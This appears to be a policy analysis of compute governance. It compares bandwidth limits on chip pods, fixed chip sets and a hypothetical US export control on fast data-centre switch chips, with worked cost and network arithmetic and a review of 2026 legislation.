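*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is the source for the last row, an experiment across four regions of the United States. The Consilience scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested several models in the same way. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four answer choices per question, which is about what a model would get by guessing.

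Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023). On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 80.6 per cent and Llama 2 scored 84.3. Meta trained Llama 2 on nearly twice as much text, and the two teams used different data, so we cannot tell from the scores how much the slow links reduced quality. Covenant-72B's training run was small by current standards. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, it took about a seventh as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3's.

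### Whether a slower limit would still work

These runs are strong evidence against a limit of 1 GB/s, since all of them apparently used slower links. They are much weaker evidence against 1 Mb/s, which is less than a hundredth of the slowest speed in the table. At 1 Mb/s, a group in the Covenant-72B run would need more than four hours to upload its update and three and a half days to download the other 19, after only 20 minutes of calculation.

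DiLoCo was also easy to detect in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test. With 500 steps between exchanges, it cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB, but each exchange produced spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, at least 150 times their threshold. Because a cheater could avoid spikes by spreading the same traffic out, Sarbakysh and Moskvin added an alarm for any total above 2 GB in an hour.

Splitting the model's layers among pods would not get around the limit either. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 1 Mb/s link could carry the intermediate results for only 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

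But the limit might slow a determined cheater by much less than a factor of 100. The cheater could try combining Covenant-72B's compression with 500 steps between exchanges. A pod of 128 H100s has about six times the computing power of eight Blackwell chips, so it could finish those steps in about 53 minutes. The upload would take 4.4 hours. If the pod kept training in the meantime, and a central server averaged and recompressed the updates to shorten the downloads, the run would be only about five times slower than without the limit. The combination might fail, because none of the published runs above uses so much compression with so few exchanges, and Lidin and colleagues say that exchanging less often makes the model worse. But a slowdown of only five-fold would still be a risky margin for a treaty.

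Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit. Scher and Thiergart think operators could compress text from 17 bits per token to less than one, which would reduce the bandwidth a pod needs from 85 KB/s to about 5 KB/s. The limit could then be cut to a tenth of its current value and still leave enough bandwidth for text, though not for images or video.

In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing, a company developing this kind of verification, proposes allowing each pod of 72 chips 1 Gb/s, the speed at which Qi and colleagues trained their 107-billion-parameter model, and relying on the pod's limited memory instead. DiLoCo requires every group to hold a full copy of the model and its training records. For a model of 60 trillion parameters, which Lucid Computing takes to be ten times the size of today's largest, that would take about 480 terabytes, but a pod has only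 13.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. A router would also assign incoming requests to pods at random, so that one pod could not easily pass its results to a chosen partner.

Lucid Computing estimates that such a training run would be at least 350 times slower, based on an AI-generated analysis of a system the company has not yet built. By the same arithmetic, a pod could hold the training data for about 1.7 trillion parameters, more than twice the size of DeepSeek-V3. The design would therefore do little to stop a country from training models of that size.

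### What the owner of a pod can still do

A pod has to be large enough to run a current model to be useful to a data centre. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, does not fit on eight H100s at 16 bits per parameter. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips partly because larger pods run models more efficiently. The owner can therefore run any finished model that fits in the pod, including one trained by someone else or stolen by a spy. A limit on pods does not restrict military or surveillance uses of such a model.

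The owner could also use the pods for reinforcement learning, because generating the model's practice attempts needs little communication between pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this as a weakness and leave open whether a bandwidth limit would slow such training. Scher and Thiergart have a similar concern about models that write training text for other models.

A single pod can also train a fairly large model, given enough time. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours to train, so 128 H800s would need about two and a half years. At their rated speed, 128 Blackwell chips would need about one year. Inspectors would have to shrink the pods as chips improved, but operators would resist if the models they wanted to run were growing.

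### Compared with refusing to sell network equipment

| | Fixed sets | Pod limits | Refusing to export network equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Redesigns the chip, protects its keys and registers each set | Supplies slow links and switches that inspectors can check | Screens buyers and applies for licences |
| Buyer | Accepts a cluster that it cannot enlarge | Rearranges its data centre and admits inspectors | Does without, or finds another supplier |
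| Inspector | Tests chips before export and looks for tampering | Visits, watches cameras and searches for hidden links | Checks shipments and traces resales |

Refusing to export network equipment needs the least new technology and no cooperation from the buyer, but the buyer can order switches from a Chinese company instead. Limiting each American chip to a fixed set would still work in that case, because the limit is inside the chip and applies whatever switch the owner attaches. It would not affect Huawei's chips, which the United States does not license. It would also make repairs harder, since the seller would have to register a replacement for any broken chip.

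Pod limits can cover every chip in a building, whoever made it, but only if the host government declares the building and lets inspectors in. Data centres under these limits would also be less flexible. Under Lucid Computing's version, for example, an AI system that searches the web or runs programs would have to do so on machines outside the pod. A government that left the agreement could restore the fast links within days. Scher and Thiergart also see an advantage in this, because governments may be more willing to accept a limit they can reverse.

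In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include fixed sets in a plan for a worldwide pause on the largest training runs. They would base the pause on computing power and use interconnect bandwidth only for secondary checks, because they consider bandwidth too complex and variable for a clear threshold.

An advantage of fixed sets for American controls on China is that BIS could require them without China's agreement. Nvidia's H200s already have to pass through an American laboratory on their way to China, and it could test the limiter. BIS would first need a chip whose owner could not disable the limiter. On-chip metering needs similar protection, and Ansari finds that it still lacks working prototypes. BIS would also have to set the outgoing limit thousands of times lower than in its 2023 example.

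## How a control on data-centre switches would compare with chip controls

A government could block sales of fast switches to China without redesigning any AI chips or sending inspectors into Chinese data centres. BIS would set a threshold, as it did for chips, and sellers would need a licence for anything above it. No government appears to have proposed such a rule, so the one examined here is an illustration. It would require a licence to send China any switch chip with a capacity above 25.6 terabits per second (Tb/s), or any finished switch that contains one.

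Makers of switch chips state capacity in one direction, so a 25.6 Tb/s chip can serve 64 ports that each send and receive at 400 Gb/s. The fastest chips on sale in 2026 have four times that capacity.

### Who makes the fastest switch chips

Broadcom, an American chip designer, began shipping its Tomahawk 6 switch chip in June 2025. The launch announcement, carried in insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025), gives its capacity as 102.4 Tb/s, twice that of any other Ethernet switch then on the market. Broadcom (2026) announced in March 2026 that it was shipping the chip in production volume. Cisco has since matched that capacity with its Silicon One G300, and both chips are made on a 3-nanometre process, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026).

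| Designer | Fastest chip | Capacity, one direction | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (US) | Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 Tb/s | TSMC, 3 nm |
| Cisco (US) | Silicon One G300 | 102.4 Tb/s | TSMC, 3 nm |
| Nvidia (US) | Spectrum-6 | 102.4 Tb/s | TSMC |
| Marvell (US) | Teralynx 10, or a newer model | At least 51.2 Tb/s | TSMC |
| Centec (China) | Its top Ethernet chip | 25.6 Tb/s | Not public |
| Huawei (China) | In-house designs | Not public | Not public |

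Broadcom does not name its manufacturer, but The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* concludes from the 3-nanometre process that it must be TSMC. All four American designers therefore seem to rely on one Taiwanese company. Its factories use American tools, so BIS can reach the chips through the foreign direct product rule, as it could with Korean memory.

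Centec, based in Suzhou, is the main Chinese company that sells switch chips to other manufacturers. BIS put it on the Entity List in March 2023. ZTE, the telecommunications company, designs some of its own network chips. Little is public about how many fast chips either company can deliver, and a company can announce a chip long before it can make it in quantity.

The manufacturing process is probably the best guide to which switch chips China can supply. Broadcom made its first 25.6 Tb/s chip on a 7-nanometre process, which Chinese factories can roughly match in limited quantities. Chips with 102.4 Tb/s use a 3-nanometre process, which China currently can't develop because of the controls on chip-making tools. A threshold of 25.6 Tb/s would therefore be about the best choice, since it is near the limit of what China can supply.

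### What a buyer would lose

Suppose a Chinese company wants to connect 8,192 AI chips in a scale-out network at 400 Gb/s each, without bottlenecks. The network has no bottlenecks if each switch below the top layer has as much bandwidth going up to the next layer as it has coming from below, so half of its ports face up and half face down.

A 51.2 Tb/s chip, which would need a licence, gives the company switches with 128 ports:

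1. Each first-layer switch uses 64 ports for AI chips, so 8,192 chips need 8,192 ÷ 64 = 128 switches.
2. Those switches have 64 ports left each, which makes 128 × 64 = 8,192 links to the second layer.
3. A second-layer switch has nothing above it and uses all 128 ports for these links, so the second layer needs 8,192 ÷ 128 = 64 switches.

The total is 192 switches. If the company can only get 25.6 Tb/s chips, each switch has 64 ports. Two layers of these can join at most 2,048 AI chips, because a second-layer switch can reach only 64 first-layer switches with 32 AI chips each. The company therefore has to add a third layer and needs 640 switches in all, with 256 in the first layer, 256 in the middle and 128 at the top.

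For any network of this kind, with N AI chips, k ports on each switch and L layers, the number of switches is

(2L − 1) × N/k.

The extra layer also adds another 8,192 links between switches. If every link is optical, each needs a transceiver at both ends.

| | 128-port switches | 64-port switches | 64-port switches in eight separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Switches | 192 | 640 | 384 |
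| Links between switches | 8,192 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Transceivers | 32,768 | 49,152 | 32,768 |
| Most switches on one route | 3 | 5 | 3 |

With three layers, the company buys more than three times as many switches and 50 per cent more transceivers. This raises the cost of the cluster by only 6 per cent, from about $370 million with the faster switches to $393 million with the slower ones, because AI chips make up most of the cost. These totals assume $40,000 for an AI chip and $1,000 for a transceiver, the round figures used earlier for the effect of an American import ban, and $50,000 for a faster, 128-port switch or $25,000 for a slower, 64-port one. Most of the increase comes from the transceivers, which the company can buy at home.

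Electricity use would rise by a similar proportion. If each switch draws 1 kilowatt, the 448 extra switches would add 448 kilowatts, and the extra optical links would add about 88 kilowatts at 13.5 picojoules per bit. If each AI chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts, the cluster already uses about 10.6 megawatts, so the increase is 5 per cent.

The longest route through the network would pass through two more switches. If each added a microsecond (another round number), exchanging gradients around a ring of all 8,192 chips would take about 0.03 seconds longer than the 5.6 seconds it takes at this bandwidth. Small messages would be delayed more in proportion to their transfer time. DeepSeek's engineers estimated that one transfer between experts takes 121 microseconds at 50 GB/s in one direction, and two more microseconds would lengthen that by less than 2 per cent.

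### How the buyer could avoid the third layer

The last column of the table describes a design that DeepSeek has used. Its machines hold eight AI chips, each with its own network adapter. The first adapter in every machine connects to one network, the second to another, and so on, for eight separate networks. With 8,192 chips, each network joins only 1,024 adapters, which 64-port switches can do in two layers. Each network needs 32 switches in the lower layer and 16 in the upper, or 48 switches, so the eight networks need 384 in total.

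Data moving between chips on different networks must first cross the machine's internal scale-up network to a chip on the right network. This puts more load on the scale-up network and takes some programming, but DeepSeek's software already moved data that way. In exchange, the company needs no more transceivers than it would with the faster switches. At the assumed prices, 384 slow switches cost the same $9.6 million as 192 fast ones. They would use about 190 kilowatts more, which is less than 2 per cent of the cluster's total.

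The control would therefore cost a competent buyer almost nothing at this size. The design works for up to 16,384 chips with 64-port switches.

Even for a buyer who keeps to a single network, 8,192 chips is close to the worst case, because it is the most that 128-port switches can connect in two layers. For 10,000 chips, both kinds of switch need three layers, so a buyer with the slower 64-port switches needs twice as many switches but no more transceivers. The gap widens again above 65,536 chips, where the 64-port switches need a fourth layer. A cluster of 131,072 chips would take 14,336 of them, compared with 5,120 of the faster switches, and a third more transceivers.

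Lowering the threshold would have a limited effect. 1,280 switches of 12.8 Tb/s, each with 32 ports, could still join the 8,192 chips in three layers, with the same number of transceivers as the 64-port version. Huawei's published figures for CloudMatrix 384 imply that each of its second-layer switch chips carries only about 10 Tb/s in one direction.

Faster adapters would make the same limit stricter over time. At 1,600 Gb/s per AI chip, a 25.6 Tb/s switch has only 16 ports. Connecting 8,192 AI chips would then take four layers and 3,584 switches, whereas with 102.4 Tb/s switches it would take three layers and 640. A buyer could again respond by dividing each connection among several networks. With eight networks, each carrying 200 Gb/s per AI chip, two layers and a total of 1,536 switches would be enough, but the buyer would have to install and maintain far more fibres.

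### The tests in the American statute

Under the statement of policy in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's rules, the government should use export controls only after considering their full effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. One accepted purpose is to restrict exports of goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms American security. The statement also describes unilateral controls on goods that are widely available abroad as generally less effective, and controls that several countries apply together as the most effective.

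Another part of the Act sets out a procedure for controlling emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. They must also let the public comment. Any control they impose must require a licence at least for countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. Officials may, but need not, require a licence for a finished product that a company sells to its customers generally. BIS can also bypass this procedure and add an item to the control list under its general powers.

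Fast switches meet the criterion of military potential reasonably well, because a large AI cluster can serve military purposes and cannot work without a network. But it cannot work without power supplies and cooling either, so being necessary to a cluster is not enough to justify a control. A fast switch's contribution should be measured by what the buyer gains from it over the next best switch, which in the example above was between nothing and 6 per cent of the cluster's cost.

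The effect of a control on foreign development would depend on the speed of the switch chips it covered. Chinese companies already have 25.6 Tb/s chips, but no company in China is known to sell one at 102.4 Tb/s. The effect on American development would probably be small at first, because Broadcom could sell to other customers much of what it would lose in China. The Next Platform describes cloud companies as so eager for capacity that they want Broadcom's next chip now, two years before it is due. The risk would come later, because sales lost to Chinese designers would fund those designers' next chips.

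The control's weakest point is its effectiveness. It could stop a particular American chip from spreading to China, but the statute is about the spread of the technology, and a Chinese buyer can get most of the benefit by using a larger number of slower chips.

### Chips and switches point by point

American companies dominate AI chips even more than switch chips. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a Washington policy group.

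| | AI chips | Switch chips above 25.6 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Few: three American companies account for nearly all capacity | Few: four American designers, which all use TSMC |
| Foreign availability | Low: Huawei's 2026 output has under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's | Low at 102.4 Tb/s, but slower Chinese chips can replace them |
| Ease of setting a threshold | Moderate: computing power needed a second test for density | Easy to measure, but no speed separates AI from other uses |
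| Civilian use | Wide, but mostly in AI | Wider: cloud storage, web services and telephone companies too |
| Substitution by quantity | Expensive: more than three Ascend 910Cs for one Blackwell chip | Cheap: at most 6% on the cost of the example cluster |
| Detection of smuggling | Difficult: 8,192 chips fill 1,024 servers | More difficult: 192 switches serve the same cluster |
| Cost to exporters | High: Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion over the H20 | Probably lower, but spread over several companies |

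The ease of substitution matters most because it determines whether the other advantages count. AI chips account for most of a cluster's cost, and the performance density test makes it expensive to replace restricted chips with a larger number of weaker ones. Switches account for a small part of the cost, so a buyer can double or triple their number without adding much to the total. A density test for switches would therefore raise a cost that is small to begin with.

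The threshold would be easy to apply, since every data sheet gives the chip's capacity and makers have no reason to understate it. But if the rule counted only single chips, sellers could get around it by combining several in one box. Six 25.6 Tb/s chips arranged in two layers, for example, make a switch with 128 ports at 400 Gb/s. A rule on finished switches would need to count the external ports, and would then also cover large routers for telephone companies.

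BIS would also have to revise the limit often. Broadcom has doubled the capacity of its fastest chip about every three years, from 25.6 Tb/s in late 2019 to 51.2 in 2022 and 102.4 in 2025. At that pace, the hypothetical limit would be a sixteenth of the newest chip's capacity by about 2031, and switches in ordinary company data centres might exceed it. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) has suggested a rolling technical threshold for AI chips, which would move as China's own chips improve. For switches, BIS could tie the limit to whatever Centec or its competitors sell in volume. That would keep the rule from blocking chips that China can already make, but officials would need reliable information about Chinese production, which they lack even for the 25.6 Tb/s chips.

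Smuggling is already a problem for the chip controls. American Action Forum attributes it mainly to the government's inability to track AI chips at scale. The problem would be worse for switches in one respect, because a smuggler needs only one of the faster switches for every 43 AI chips. Each bare switch chip costs about as much as an AI chip, so the profit on one might be similar. But the example cluster would need only 192 of them, compared with thousands of AI chips. They would fit in a few boxes, and customs officers would have far fewer chances to notice them.

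### How allies could join

Because Russia can block any addition to Wassenaar's common list, the United States and several partners have already imposed controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment outside Wassenaar. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes how the governments agreed on technical parameters in private and each put them into national law. BIS gave most of its new entries numbers with a 9 in the third position, such as 4A906 for quantum computers, to distinguish them from Wassenaar entries.

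The September 2024 rule requires a licence to export these goods to any country, but exempts countries that have adopted equivalent controls. BIS keeps a table of those countries and can add another once it changes its law. Officials presume approval for friendly countries that have not yet done so, presume denial for China, and judge applications for other countries case by case. Copying the control therefore makes trade easier, though a friendly country that does not copy it can still buy the goods with some paperwork. The Act also requires the United States to propose such controls to Wassenaar, which could adopt them if its members ever agreed.

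The most important partners for a control on switches, Taiwan and Israel, are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though both have their own export control laws. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Taiwanese companies such as Accton assemble many of the finished switches. Nvidia develops much of its networking equipment in Israel, at the former Mellanox. An agreement among the United States, Taiwan and Israel would cover most of the world's fastest switch chips outside China and would not need Russia's vote.

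BIS would have to change one part of the model, the worldwide licence requirement. That requirement is tolerable for quantum computers because very few are sold, but data centres everywhere install fast switches by the thousand. BIS would do better to require licences only for China and other embargoed destinations, as it did for high-bandwidth memory. It could then no longer offer friendly countries an exemption as a reward, as the 2024 rule does, because they would not need licences anyway.

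Congress is considering a harsher way to get allies to cooperate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, concerns chip-making equipment. The version introduced in April would give allied countries that make such equipment 150 days to match American controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. The United States would then apply its own controls to exports from countries that had not done so.

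A deadline like that would be a mistake for switches. Chinese companies needed only a month's notice to stockpile memory in 2024, and a switch lasts for years. Five months would be enough to buy the switches for every cluster that China could plausibly fill with AI chips. The 2024 rule avoided this problem for most items by taking effect the day it was published, after the governments had finished negotiating.

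### What Washington was considering in 2026

TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) summarises reports by Reuters and Bloomberg on a draft of new American rules for AI chip exports worldwide, which the press obtained in March 2026. The draft grouped purchases by the number of chips. Purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips would get a simple review, foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 might need assurances from their governments, and installations near 200,000 could face inspections by American officials.

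One part of the draft did concern networking. To qualify for an exemption, a buyer would have to run software that prevents the chips from being linked into large clusters. The fixed sets that researchers have proposed have the same aim, but software on the buyer's own machines is the easiest kind of limit to remove. The summary mentions no switches or cables, and Tom's Hardware's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia AMD AI hardware* describes the licences in terms of AI processors. Only 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* includes "networking hardware" among the goods covered, without naming any product or threshold. The phrase may be a loose description of the chips' built-in links, so it is not enough to conclude that the draft covered switches. The draft does not seem to have become a rule.

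Current practice also leaves out switches. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) gives data-centre builders examples of what American controls cover: supercomputers, advanced chips and products containing them, certain high-bandwidth memory and certain servers. The examples do not include switches.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three measures on export controls: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Congress was reportedly on track to pass that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), within days. The wording of the three measures below dates from the spring and summer, and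 negotiators may have changed it since, so it is a guide to what the sponsors intended.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing that they have not been diverted, such as a signal to a trusted server that confirms their location. The text that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), excludes "network switch integrated circuits whose dominant function is routing traffic". Huizenga evidently wanted to avoid covering switches by accident, but his wording would also be a useful definition for anyone who wanted to control them.

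The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has no such exclusion, and its wording could cover switch chips. Besides chips already classified under 3A090, it covers any integrated circuit with at least one "digital processing unit" and interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more. Intel gave its Chinese customers the same figure in 2025, and an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives repeated it in June. Tomahawk 6 carries 12,800 GB/s in each direction, nearly 12 times the limit, and even a 25.6 Tb/s chip carries 3,200 GB/s.

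Coverage then depends on whether a switch chip contains a digital processing unit, a term missing from the bill's list of definitions. The sponsors were clearly thinking of AI chips, and BIS has written that it does not intend its chip controls to apply to telecommunications equipment. But a switch chip processes digital data, and some also add up gradients for the AI chips. The bill excludes central processors and chips not meant for data centres, and Tomahawk 6 is neither. A lawyer could also argue that Congress chose not to exclude switches here, because Huizenga's text shows it knew how to.

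If BIS or a court accepted that argument, the result would be much stricter than the hypothetical control. BIS would have to refuse all licences for covered chips to China until two weeks after the Commerce Department had sent Congress a strategy on AI competition, and it could not adjust the technical limits until 24 months after Congress had received the strategy. BIS is more likely to publish guidance that the law does not cover switches. Congress could prevent the question from arising by copying Huizenga's exclusion into the second bill.

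The MATCH Act would have little effect on switches. American and allied governments would deny the facilities it covers every item subject to American regulations, so a switch for a covered chip factory's own computers would need a licence, but the same switch for an AI data centre would not. A June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) calls for an assessment of AI chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon, including the chips' interconnect bandwidth. If Congress adopts it, the assessment would help show how much China's chips depend on better networks.

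### The case for a control

No lawmaker, company or research group appears to have argued publicly for a limit on data-centre switch chips. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's request concerned photonics, and proposals for fixed sets would limit connections rather than sales. The case for a limit on switch chips therefore has to be built from what is known about Chinese systems.

A control on data-centre switches could limit the usefulness of AI chips that BIS cannot license. Huawei and other Chinese designers will sell AI chips whatever the United States does, and because each is weaker than an Nvidia chip, a Chinese cluster needs more of them and more equipment to connect them. Refusing to supply that equipment is one of the few ways to make the chips less useful after they leave the factory. The American position is also unusually strong at present, with four suppliers, one manufacturer and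 no known Chinese product at 102.4 Tb/s. The record of export controls on memory suggests that a switch control should take effect before buyers have built up a stock.

The control could have a larger effect on the scale-up network than the calculation for the scale-out network suggests. Broadcom sells Tomahawk 6 for both networks. The switch chip has 512 lanes at 200 Gb/s, counted in one direction, so a single layer of switches can connect up to 512 AI chips, with one lane from each AI chip to every switch. A 25.6 Tb/s switch chip has only 128 lanes at the same speed, so a single layer could connect only 128 AI chips. A larger group would need a second layer, which is expensive at scale-up speeds. A Blackwell chip sends 900 GB/s over NVLink, 18 times what a 400 Gb/s adapter carries, so each additional layer needs about 18 times as much optical capacity as it would in a scale-out network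 using those adapters. Smaller Chinese designers that have no switch chips of their own would be most affected.

A control would also slow China's chip production a little. If Chinese factories have to make the replacement switch chips on the same 7-nanometre lines as AI processors, the 640 switch chips for the example cluster would take up capacity that could otherwise make AI chips. The cluster has 8,192 AI chips, so it needs about one switch chip for every 13 AI chips, or one for every 21 if the buyer uses eight separate networks. These ratios don't measure the share of capacity used, because the two kinds of chip differ in size.

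### The case against

Nobody seems to have argued publicly against this control, presumably because nobody has proposed it. BIS comes closest to an opponent, since it has twice left telecommunications equipment out of its chip rules. American Action Forum argues that wider controls in general will at best slow China, because of smuggling, gaps among allies, substitution and the cost to American companies. All four reasons apply to switches, and three of them apply more strongly than to AI chips.

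The main argument against a switch control is that it would give China very little reason to change its plans. It would add at most 6 per cent to the cost of a cluster, and close to nothing if the buyer used a design that DeepSeek has already published. Chinese buyers would lose the largest single-layer groups, but they could still connect 128 chips in one layer, more than the 72 in Nvidia's current racks, and Huawei has joined 384 using two layers of slower switch chips. Huawei, the Chinese company with the most AI chips to connect, would lose nothing, because American companies already need a licence to sell it a switch.

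Chinese cloud companies that are not on the Entity List can now choose the faster American switches. The control would give them a reason to buy from Centec, ZTE or Huawei instead. With guaranteed customers, the Chinese designers would have the money to improve their chips. In its letter of August 2025, the House committee treated China's dependence on American hardware as something to preserve. That reasoning fits switches better than AI chips, because a switch adds little to what a Chinese cluster can do.

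China could also retaliate by slowing export licences for indium phosphide. A switch control would therefore risk a shortage in the largest US clusters to make Chinese ones slightly more expensive.

The case against a control is weaker for chips designed mainly for scale-up networks than for a general limit at 25.6 Tb/s. An additional layer of switches is a bigger drawback in those networks, and ordinary cloud companies would lose less. But a limit on these chips would need a definition that separates them from other Ethernet switches, which is difficult while Broadcom sells the same chip for both purposes. BIS could avoid this problem by using its power to require licences for a named supercomputer. It would then restrict switches only for the few clusters that worry it most.
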